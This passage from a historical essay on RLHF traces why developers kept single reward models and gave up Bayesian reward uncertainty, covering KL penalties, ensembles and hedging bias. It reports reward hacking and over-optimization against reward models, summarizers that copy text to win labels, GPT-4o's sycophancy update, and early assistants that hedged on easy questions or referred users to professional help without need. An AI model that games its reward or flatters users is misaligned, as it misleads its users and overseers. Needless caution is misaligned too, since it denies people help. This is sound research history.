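Ibarz and colleagues had another remedy for errors in the reward model, which was to keep collecting labels during training. When they froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it, the agent learned to exploit loopholes in three of the games. The predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed. They found no lasting exploitation when labels kept arriving, because labelers could mark down a new trick as soon as it became common.

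That remedy was harder to use with language models. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to OpenAI's 774-million-parameter GPT-2. Labelers picked the best of four texts. The researchers used about 5,000 of these choices to make story continuations more cheerful or descriptive, and 60,000 for each of two summarization tasks. For summarization, they updated the reward model throughout training, which gave the best results but was difficult to run. A bug in any part could stop the whole system, and by the time the researchers identified a careless labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. They planned to collect data in batches instead and freeze the reward model during each round of reinforcement learning.

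Ziegler and colleagues used a single reward model and gave no reason for leaving out the ensemble. They noted that batches suit active learning, in which a system picks the most informative questions, and listed several methods for it.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) switched to collecting comparisons in batches but did not adopt active learning. Their 64,832 comparisons covered Reddit post summaries written by many versions of their models, and they said they had no systematic plan for which versions to sample. They too used one reward model at a time and gave no reason for not using an ensemble.

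Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model with three to ten random seeds and kept the version that did best on validation data, because the order of the data and the initial weights of the last layer affected the results. They had therefore trained something like an ensemble and discarded all but one member. The versions may have been too alike to be useful as an ensemble, since Gleave and Irving later found that disagreement among reward models built from the same language model was only weakly related to their errors.

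The extra compute an ensemble needs may have played a part, although neither language-model paper mentions it. The 2017 reward models for robotics had two layers of 64 units each. The larger 2020 reward model had 6.7 billion parameters, as many as the language model it was used to train, and every model in an ensemble would have had to score each summary. Training that language model with reinforcement learning already took about 320 GPU-days.

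But choosing questions carefully could also save more on labeling in 2020 than in 2017. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labels at the US minimum wage, so halving the number of labels would have saved $18. The summarization data in 2020 took thousands of hours of labelers' time.

### Was there nothing to invert?

One explanation for the divergence is that RLHF starts from people's choices between outputs, not from a reward written by a designer. Two of the inputs that inverse reward design needs are the written proxy reward and the alternatives its designer could have written, and RLHF has no obvious counterpart to either. This was true from the beginning, at non-profits as well as companies.

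Summarization did have a written proxy, the standard metric ROUGE, which scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with labelers only about 57% of the time on summaries from their supervised models, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the models trained with human feedback. Inferring the intended reward from ROUGE would have added little to 64,832 direct human comparisons.

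This explanation works for inverse reward design but much less well for the wider idea of keeping a posterior, which never depended on a written reward. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had applied Bayesian inference to comparisons of behavior in 2012. Christiano and colleagues knew this work and followed its approach to asking questions, but they doubted that its methods would extend to complex tasks or real people because it relied on hand-coded features and simulated answers.

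In 2020, Jeon and colleagues proposed a framework that treats both comparisons and written rewards as choices a person makes. It requires specifying, for each signal, the options the person had and a "grounding" that links each option to robot behavior.

| What the person does | Options | Behavior each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two clips | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Gives a demonstration | Every behavior they could have shown | That behavior |
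| Writes a reward | Every reward they could have written | What the robot would do in training under that reward |
| Gives an instruction in words | Every instruction they could have given | Any behavior that fits the instruction |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |

Jeon and colleagues also gave a reason for using the exponential formula that Bradley–Terry and inverse reward design share. If we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average, the exponential formula gives the distribution that requires no further assumptions about how they choose.

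Comparisons make part of the Bayesian calculation easier. Alice's written reward left the probability that lava is costly at 50%. Suppose she now watches one clip of the robot taking the two-step route through lava and another of it taking the six-step detour, and prefers the detour. If lava is harmless, the routes are worth −2 and −6, and she would choose the detour about 2% of the time (with $b=1$). If lava is costly, they are worth −8 and −6, and she would choose it 88% of the time. The posterior probability that lava is costly rises to 98%.

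The denominator in each of these probabilities has only two terms, one for each clip, and neither requires planning. This avoids the integral over every proxy Alice could have written, which made inverse reward design so hard to compute. Representing a distribution over rewards is still hard when the reward is a neural network with billions of parameters, but this difficulty comes from the type of reward model and would exist with or without a written proxy.

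Jeon and colleagues also combined the two kinds of evidence in a small case study. They considered 1,371 possible rewards for a robot arm that had to trade off efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. A written reward that worked in two training environments left many candidates, some of which moved the arm badly in two new environments. One correction to the arm's path and one comparison removed enough candidates that every remaining reward produced the right motion in all four environments. The researchers assumed that the person never makes a mistake and that three features are enough, so the study illustrates how the evidence combines but does not show that the method would work at scale.

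RLHF also contains more designer-written material than the explanation suggests. The 2017 instructions to contractors were close to reward functions. For the one-legged robot, contractors were told to prefer the clip in which it moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by height. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human feedback beat the simulated labeler, apparently because contractors were told to prefer an upright robot.

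Such instructions can leave things out, just as Alice's reward did. Ziegler and colleagues told labelers to penalize inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. Their models learned to copy whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% for Reddit. The researchers suggested that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and that some labelers may have used it as a quick check for accuracy.

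Stiennon and colleagues responded by managing the labelers more closely. They wrote detailed criteria, trained labelers on examples, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often labelers agreed with the researchers. They fixed the omission by rewriting the instructions, whereas the Berkeley approach would have had a machine infer what was missing. That inference would have taken a great deal of computation. A direct equivalent of inverse reward design would have had to predict how labelers would apply each alternative set of instructions and what model would result from training on their answers. This would have replaced the planning problem that slowed the 2017 experiments with a full RLHF run.

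The other reason to doubt the explanation is that a fitted reward model is itself a proxy. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of language models to optimize one of their earlier reward models more and more strongly. Labelers liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the reward model's predictions of quality kept rising. By the end, its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Alice's problem with lava has the same structure. Two rewards can agree on every pair that labelers compared but disagree about summaries unlike any of them, and the comparisons can't show which reward is right.

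So the lack of a written reward can explain why nobody ran inverse reward design on RLHF data, but not why developers kept only one reward model. The return of designed rewards in language model training will test this explanation more directly.

### The KL penalty as a substitute

OpenAI's researchers understood that a reward model is reliable only near its training data. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by adding a KL penalty, which the Atari work had not used. If labelers have mostly compared text from models close to the reference, distance from the reference is a reasonable guide to how little data the reward model has. The penalty also takes little compute, since it requires only the probability of each response under a frozen copy of the language model. It had another use in the story tasks, where labelers judged only the style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep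 the text coherent and on topic.

With the penalty, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$$

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a result by Korbak and colleagues showing that training with a KL penalty approximates Bayesian inference. But the resulting posterior is a distribution over responses. The formula treats the reward as known and doesn't represent uncertainty about it.

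If two answers have the same score and the same probability under the reference model, the formula gives them the same final probability, even if thousands of comparisons support one score and almost none support the other. The penalty can also lower the probability of an answer whose reward is well established. With $\beta=0.05$, the value in Stiennon and colleagues' main runs, an answer that is 100 times less likely than another under the reference model has to score 0.23 higher to end up equally likely.

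This mismatch occurred in the summarization data. The final reward models learned from more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries by two models that reinforcement learning had moved far from the reference, to KL distances of 9.4 and 19.0. The final language models ended up at distances of 14 and 18. Labelers had therefore provided a good deal of evidence about text at these distances, but the penalty was the same as it would have been without any.

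Another of their results shows that distance from the reference is a poor measure of how much a model has exploited its reward model. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates $N$ summaries and keeps the one with the highest score. When the two methods reached the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, but reinforcement learning had moved the model further from the reference. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty increases the proxy reward at a given distance, but not the true reward.

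The trained model can also exploit a large reward error while its KL distance from the reference model stays small. Suppose the reference model produces a strange answer once in a million times, and the trained model produces it once in a hundred. This adds only about 0.08 to the KL distance. If the reward model wrongly scores that answer 1,000, the average reward rises by 10, but with $\beta=0.05$ the penalty is only about 0.004. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) concludes more generally that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors, meaning errors whose extremes are too large and too frequent.

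A bug at OpenAI showed that the KL penalty protects fluency. Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so that training still favored natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, which the reversed reward treated as high ones. While the researchers slept, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English.

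Later methods add a penalty for uncertainty about the reward. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) keeps the KL penalty and subtracts a second one that grows with this uncertainty, and *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) lowers the reward where the reward model's estimate is uncertain.

RLHF still typically uses a KL penalty in 2026, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), though some large training runs for reasoning now omit it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a model can follow a faulty reward but doesn't correct the reward.

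## From 2020: Commercial incentives in the training of assistants

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020 and soon used RLHF to make its products. Its researchers had already dropped the 2017 ensemble by 2018, when the company had no language model to sell. Pressure to sell language models therefore doesn't explain why they stopped approximating a posterior over rewards, and can at most explain why nobody brought the ensemble back.

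Commercial incentives could have limited the uptake of Bayesian reward inference in several ways. Companies may have chosen the simplest method that was good enough to ship. They may have trained for whatever users and raters reward, which could discourage a model from asking questions or admitting doubt. Or they may have cared little about rare failures, the main thing a posterior guards against.

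### Two assistants

OpenAI put a first version of InstructGPT, trained only on demonstrations, into its paid service in early 2021. Customers who tried such early versions supplied about 80% of the prompts for the reward model's training data. The finished models had between 1.3 billion and 175 billion parameters, but Ouyang and colleagues used only 6-billion-parameter reward models because this saved a lot of compute and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

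Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second. For the largest InstructGPT model, supervised tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of pretraining. Labelers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on this kind of training was a better investment than building larger models.

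Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described a similar system at Anthropic, which did not release its Claude assistant to the public until 2023. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the better of two replies at each turn. In separate "red-teaming" conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two.

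| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Largest language model | 175 billion parameters | 52 billion parameters |
| Reward models | 6 billion parameters | Seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion |
| Human judgments | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers for each of 33,000 prompts | About 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness |
| Source of the answers | Mostly models trained on demonstrations | Early models, then newly trained ones |

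Anthropic collected the last 22,000 helpfulness comparisons over about five weeks. Roughly once a week, the researchers retrained the reward model and the language model, then asked crowdworkers to compare the new model's replies. To test whether this helped, they trained models on two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came entirely from the earliest model, and the other was an even mix of early, intermediate and recent data. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained on the mix.

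As in the Atari work, new labels address some of the same errors that a posterior does, and the developer doesn't need to know in advance where the reward model is uncertain. But new labels correct only the mistakes that raters notice, and Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work.

Anthropic relied on the KL penalty much less than OpenAI did. It used a coefficient of 0.001, so even at a KL distance of 100 the penalty was only 0.1. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

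### The simplest method that worked

Both papers show a preference for simple methods. Bai and colleagues used the reward model's score directly as the reward "for simplicity" and because earlier work had done so, though they saw no good reason for it. They suspected that punishing bad behavior more heavily might improve the model's worst outputs. Their crowdworkers also recorded how strongly they preferred one reply over the other, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal.

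Their general argument for simplicity was about safety. They wanted a small set of techniques that would work across many problems, because they expected case-by-case fixes to treat only visible symptoms. Ouyang and colleagues came closer to a commercial argument when they warned that companies might not adopt an alignment method with a high "tax" (one that makes the model worse at other things). They presented RLHF as a low-tax method. They had only one contractor label most comparisons, "for cost reasons."

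The compute needed for an ensemble is a less convincing reason for OpenAI to have used one reward model. Five reward models of the size used for InstructGPT would have had 30 billion parameters in total, about a sixth as many as the largest language model. Even if they had doubled the compute used for reinforcement learning, the extra 60 petaflop/s-days would have been less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. The engineering work might have been a bigger obstacle. At Anthropic, where the largest reward model was as big as the largest language model, an ensemble of five would have needed 260 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues also found that larger reward models were more robust, so a single large model was a reasonable way to use the same compute.

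Both companies did train several reward models, for other purposes. To test whether a reward model would generalize to new people, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained five reward models, leaving out a different group each time. The models predicted the choices of labelers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time.

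Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model to score well on one reward model and used the other as a check. The two reward models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. This gap is a sign of over-optimization. A developer could have subtracted it from the reward, but the researchers used it to study the problem. They had the hardware and skill to measure disagreement between reward models, so a lack of either cannot explain why they trained against only one.

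### Questions and hedges

A posterior over what someone wants is most useful if the machine can ask them clarifying questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggested that ordinary preference labels discourage such questions because raters judge only the next reply. Suppose five people ask who won the football, three meaning soccer and two American football. An answer about soccer satisfies three of them immediately, while asking which game they mean satisfies none, so the question loses the comparison even though it would let the assistant satisfy all five on its next turn.

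Each round of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning consisted of one prompt and one response, so a clarifying question could earn no reward for the better answer that might follow. The instructions for the final evaluations listed asking for clarification as helpful when a request was too confusing. But Ouyang and colleagues also told labelers to infer what the user meant and to skip very unclear prompts, which removed many of the cases in which a clarifying question would have been the best response.

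Zhang and colleagues tried labeling each clarifying question by the answer it eventually led to. They simulated users with different interpretations of the same query and trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Compared with models trained on standard labels, these scored 4 to 5% higher on a combined measure of how many correct answers they gave and how many they missed, and were about 3% more accurate at judging when to ask. The experiment shows that labeling can be improved, but it did not measure how human raters treat clarifying questions, so the claim that raters dislike them is still a conjecture.

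*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) provides more direct evidence about hedging. It reports how often phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps" appeared in four datasets used to train an open reward model, including comparisons published by OpenAI and Anthropic. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. A text with a hedge was therefore preferred about 47% of the time, a slight disadvantage.

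The reward model trained on these datasets penalized hedges much more heavily. Its average score was 4.03 for plain statements and −1.86 for hedged ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap means the plain statement would be preferred more than 99% of the time. Part of the difference may come from the test, which used openings such as "I think it's" with no answer after them. The reward model had probably seen little text like that, but a single score doesn't indicate whether the input is unfamiliar.

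Bai and colleagues found a similar problem at Anthropic. In its three most confident mistakes on one set of test comparisons, their reward model preferred a polished but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, it strongly preferred an explanation of US presidential elections that contained several errors. People had written that explanation, while all the training examples came from language models, which may be why the reward model misjudged it. The members of an ensemble might have disagreed about an answer so unlike the training data.

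The bias against hedged answers persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every model it tested scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A correction to the reward models reduced the bias in all of them, but this may not be enough, since *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that earlier training data also affect how a language model expresses doubt.

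Slightly penalizing hedges can leave users worse off. In a trivia game reported in *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants accepted plain answers about 90% of the time, as often as answers that claimed certainty. They chose to look up hedged answers about 90% of the time. When only wrong answers were hedged, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. A rater who compares two replies once gets little benefit from such hedges.

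But human feedback can also produce too much caution. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to reward "epistemic humility," and suspected this was why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the outcome could not be predicted accurately. Some early Anthropic models recommended professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. In both cases, developers' choices about what to label and reward had a large effect.

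Users may also like being asked clarifying questions. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half first answered two clarifying questions, and the assistant's recommendation followed their answers. This group was more satisfied and felt better understood. That gives companies a reason to add such questions, and by September 2026 documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic described assistants that ask them.

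The questions also made people less careful. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke one of their stated requirements. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. Asking questions can therefore resolve uncertainty about what someone wants but make them more likely to miss other mistakes.

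Raters' dislike of hedging, where it exists, can help explain why assistants rarely admit doubt, but it does much less to explain why developers keep one reward model. A penalty for uncertain rewards is applied during training, out of users' sight, and doesn't require the finished assistant to hedge or ask questions, so a company could train against several reward models even if its customers hated both behaviors.

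### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a company following user approval too closely is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The model had become sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions.

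OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, and it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A weighted total can hide a conflict like this. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 2 points and a flattering one 0, while user ratings give them 0 and 3. With weights of 70% and 30%, the frank answer wins by 1.4 to 0.9. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1. The totals don't show that the two signals disagree, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues wanted a machine to keep that information.

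Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI later said that it had launched the model because of the positive signals from users, despite the testers' doubts, and that this was the wrong decision. It did not mention revenue in its account.

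An ensemble of reward models would probably not have prevented the problem. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. With ratings from even a small share of them, reward models trained on different samples would probably all have scored flattery highly. The ensemble's uncertainty would therefore have been low, as it was when Mindermann and colleagues gave their machine the wrong kind of reward function. OpenAI needed a better account of why people press thumbs-up, and of the difference between enjoying a reply and benefiting from it.

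OpenAI seemed to recognize this when it wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly," which is close to the Berkeley view of feedback as evidence. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, quotes the first statement in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." The promised remedies mostly concerned testing and release decisions. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and block releases over problems with a model's behavior even when user tests looked good.

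### Rare failures

Bai and colleagues wrote that they had essentially focused on average behavior. They called the study of worst cases a clear next step and expected it to become more pressing as AI systems advanced. These statements show their priorities, but they do not show that Anthropic considered a posterior and decided that rare failures cost too little to justify one.

The company also put considerable effort into preventing harmful replies, and about 27% of its comparisons came from red-teaming. The researchers also built a detector for unusual requests, which measured how far a prompt's internal representation lay from those of ordinary requests for help. Without any harmful examples, the detector at best scored a harmful prompt as more unusual than an ordinary one about 85% of the time. A version given ten harmful examples reached 94%. This approach treats unfamiliar inputs with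 caution, much as the Berkeley group wanted, but it responds to unusual user requests, not to uncertainty about the reward.

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is stronger evidence that a company discounted some kinds of failure. OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they focused on direct harm by malicious users. The company had used tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch, and it had no test for sycophancy. Yet sycophancy was a common failure rather than a rare one, and the episode shows that the company overlooked a type of harm. A posterior over the existing reward signals might also have missed that harm.

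Rare failures can be expensive for a large company. At 500 million users a week, a problem that affects one user in a million affects 500 people every week, and any of them can publish the result. Companies therefore have a stronger commercial reason to prevent visible, embarrassing failures than to prevent harm that users don't notice or can't trace to the model. This is an inference about incentives that fits the public record, but the companies have not given it as their motive.

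### What the developers wanted

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that he had wanted to get a basic method working so that researchers could move on to harder problems, such as supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge. He recalled that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical.

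He also argued that much of the earlier alignment research would be necessary only if RLHF needed a prohibitive number of labels. That could explain why someone in his position might pass over Bayesian reward inference, though he did not single it out. If a few thousand comparisons are enough to train a useful system, there is less need to extract all the information possible from each one.

Christiano thought RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. A critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of investment. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success more to its conversational format, easy access and a better underlying model. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved much worse and had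 apparently been trained without RLHF, though this was a guess.

This was a dispute about RLHF's effects, and Christiano was defending his own work after ChatGPT had succeeded. His account is still the most direct evidence of why one of RLHF's main developers pursued it, and it describes a research strategy. Neither he nor his critic suggested that keeping several reward models would have reduced a company's sales.

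The Allen Institute, which developed Tülu 3, was not the only developer with nothing to sell that made similar choices. OpenAssistant, an open project built largely by volunteers, produced the reward model that gave hedged statements such low scores. Like Tülu 3, that model drew on companies' data, in this case comparisons published by OpenAI and Anthropic. Zhang and colleagues, university researchers who wanted models to ask more questions, represented a user's possible meanings as a set of answers, then combined the simulated users' judgments into ordinary preference labels.

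Companies would have had one financial reason to use uncertainty estimates if the estimates could have reduced the number of comparisons they paid people to judge. OpenAI was already saving money by collecting only one person's judgment for most comparisons.

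## From 2022: Putting uncertainty back into language reward models

Estimates of reward uncertainty save money on labels only if they cost less than the labels and help identify the useful ones. They could also make training safer by steering a language model away from answers whose scores might be wrong. From 2022, researchers tested both uses on language models. Their results bear on whether developers kept a single reward model because estimating uncertainty cost too much or because it helped too little.

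### What a posterior costs

Implementing inverse reward design literally would have taken too much compute, because each proxy reward in its doubly intractable posterior would have needed a separate reinforcement learning run. Such a run took 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest InstructGPT model, so a sample of 100 proxies would have taken 6,000 petaflop/s-days, well over the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. One of the 2017 approximations also needs a new run for each candidate true reward, so 1,000 candidates would have added another 60,000 petaflop/s-days.

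Best-of-$N$ sampling would have taken less compute, because the same pool of answers can be reused for every reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, generated and scored 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts in about 700 GPU-hours, using a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. Each extra reward would still have to score all 12.5 million answers.

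A posterior based on comparisons avoids the problem, since its likelihood needs only the scores of the two answers. Developers must still represent many plausible reward models at once, which takes fewer resources if the models share parts. A head is the small network at the end of a reward model that turns the language model's internal representation of an answer into a score. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that add to them. For an ensemble of $K$ reward models, the options compare as follows.

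| Method | What developers train | What they store | Work to score one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with separate pretraining | $K$ language models, then $K$ reward models | $K$ full models | $K$ full passes |
| Ensemble from one pretrained model | $K$ reward models | $K$ full models | $K$ full passes |
| LoRA ensemble | $K$ adapters | One model and $K$ adapters | $K$ full passes |
| Small heads | $K$ heads | One model and $K$ heads | One full pass and $K$ small ones |
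| Laplace approximation on a linear head | One head | One model, one head and a matrix | One full pass and a matrix multiplication |
| Weight averaging | $K$ reward models | One full model | One full pass, with no uncertainty estimate |

Researchers disagreed about whether ordinary ensembles were computationally demanding. Coste and colleagues considered them relatively undemanding, because fine-tuning a few more copies of a model takes much less compute than pretraining a larger one. In *WARM*, a 2024 Google DeepMind paper, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues objected that the memory and compute needed for scoring grow in proportion to the number of members, which makes ensembles a poor match for ever larger reward models. Coste and colleagues were considering the compute needed to obtain the reward models, the largest of which had 1.3 billion parameters, whereas Ramé and colleagues were considering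 the resources needed to run them throughout reinforcement learning.

### A negative result on choosing comparisons

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving tested whether an ensemble could reduce the number of labels needed. They estimated that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work. Gleave was a Berkeley researcher interning at DeepMind, and Irving had worked on the 2018 Atari paper and the 2019 language-model paper that left the ensemble out.

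Their main reward models had 417 million parameters. All members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained language model but had different random last layers. For each member, they also gave a random half of the comparisons double weight and ignored the rest. They hid the labels on the 92,858 training comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected for Reddit posts. The system drew 16 comparisons at random, uncovered the label of the one it rated most informative, and repeated this until it had 4,096 labels.

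"Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models" (2022) tested three ways of choosing which comparisons to use for training an ensemble of reward models. The first favored comparisons whose outcomes were hardest to predict. The second, like the 2017 Atari work, favored those on which the ensemble's members disagreed most. The third picked a member at random and chose the comparisons it scored highest. None did significantly better than choosing comparisons at random.

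One possible cause was poor uncertainty estimates, and another was that all the comparisons were about equally informative. To find out, Gleave and Irving fitted a reward model to all the data and used it as a simulated labeler. They knew the exact probability of each of its answers, so they could check whether the ensemble disagreed most where its predictions were most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and reached 0.36 at best, with 42 members, when disagreement explained about 13% of the variance in error.

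The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. When it predicted a 70% chance that people would prefer one summary over another, they did so about 70% of the time. But it was bad at separating uncertainty caused by gaps in what it had learned from uncertainty caused by noise in people's judgments.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar. Fine-tuning needs little data because it stays close to the pretrained model, but this also limits how much the members can differ. They suggested pretraining several smaller language models instead. They also thought an ensemble of thousands might work, judging by how slowly the correlation rose.

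The study covered one task, and the system could choose only among existing pairs of summaries. The paper appeared in March 2022, the same month as the InstructGPT paper, so it cannot explain what OpenAI left out. But it gave later developers a reason to expect little from the ensembles that were easiest to build.

### Ensembles against over-optimization

Estimates too crude to choose questions might still catch the worst errors in a reward model. Coste and colleagues tested this with a simulated labeler, a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgment. They trained five smaller reward models on its choices, all with the same data but different random seeds, and combined their scores $R_1,\dots,R_5$ in three ways:

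- the mean, $\bar R$;
- the worst case, $\min_i R_i$;
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, $\bar R-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_i)$.

Suppose four members give an answer 3 points and the fifth gives it −2. The mean is 2 and the worst case is −2. The variance is 4, so with $\lambda=0.5$ the penalized score is $2 - 0.5 \times 4 = 0$. A second answer that gets 1.5 from every member scores 1.5 under all three rules. The first answer therefore ranks higher under averaging but lower under the two cautious rules.

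In best-of-$N$ sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model. The gain reached about 75% when the researchers mislabeled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. With these noisy labels, averaging still led to over-optimization, but the cautious rules did not.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. Accounting for reward uncertainty therefore prevented over-optimization that the KL penalty alone could prevent only by also holding back good answers. The benefit persisted with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters,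 nearly the size of the language model being trained, and leveled off at four or five ensemble members.

The gold model made these results easier to obtain because its choices did not contain the habits that human raters share. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human comparisons for two of its three tasks and also tested Gleave and Irving's diagnosis. The researchers, all at Google, pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy into five reward models, giving 25 of each size. These were about equally accurate on familiar data, but when two of them from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

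The researchers had a larger reward model compare the chosen summaries with those of a language model trained only on demonstrations. Summaries chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model won 85.3% of the time on average. Five reward models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and five from separate runs raised it to 90%. Gleave and Irving were right that shared pretraining limits an ensemble, but separate pretraining added less than three percentage points.

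Pretraining each member of a varied ensemble separately also took a lot of compute. If pretraining compute grows in proportion to model size, pretraining a 6-billion-parameter model like the one behind InstructGPT's reward model took about 125 petaflop/s-days. Pretraining four more would have taken about 500, roughly eight times as much as reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model. Compute therefore explains the limited uptake of varied ensembles much better than that of ensembles that share a pretrained model, though the latter also gave smaller improvements.

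The cautious rules added little in these experiments. Plain averaging usually matched or nearly matched the best rule, and the worst-case rule generally did worse. The cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on one summarization task. Most of the benefit came from a better estimate of the reward, as it had when Ratner and colleagues' robots planned with the posterior mean.

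As in Lavaland, the worst-case rule needed a fixed reference point, because the lowest score in an ensemble may come from a member that scores every answer low. To provide one, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

No method of combining an ensemble's scores helps when all its reward models make the same mistake. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When training rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble scored these changes highly, so there was little disagreement to penalize.

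*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this result. As an ensemble grows, training converges on the policy that suits the members' average reward, including any bias they share. In a simple case, each member's error is a shared part $b$ plus an independent part with variance $s^2$. The mean squared error of the average of $K$ members is then

$$b^2+\frac{s^2}{K}$$

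If $b$ and $s$ are both 1, five members reduce the error from 2 to 1.2, and no number of members can reduce it below 1.

### Weight averaging and Gemma

Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model, with different settings and data orders, and averaged their weights. This produced a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals.

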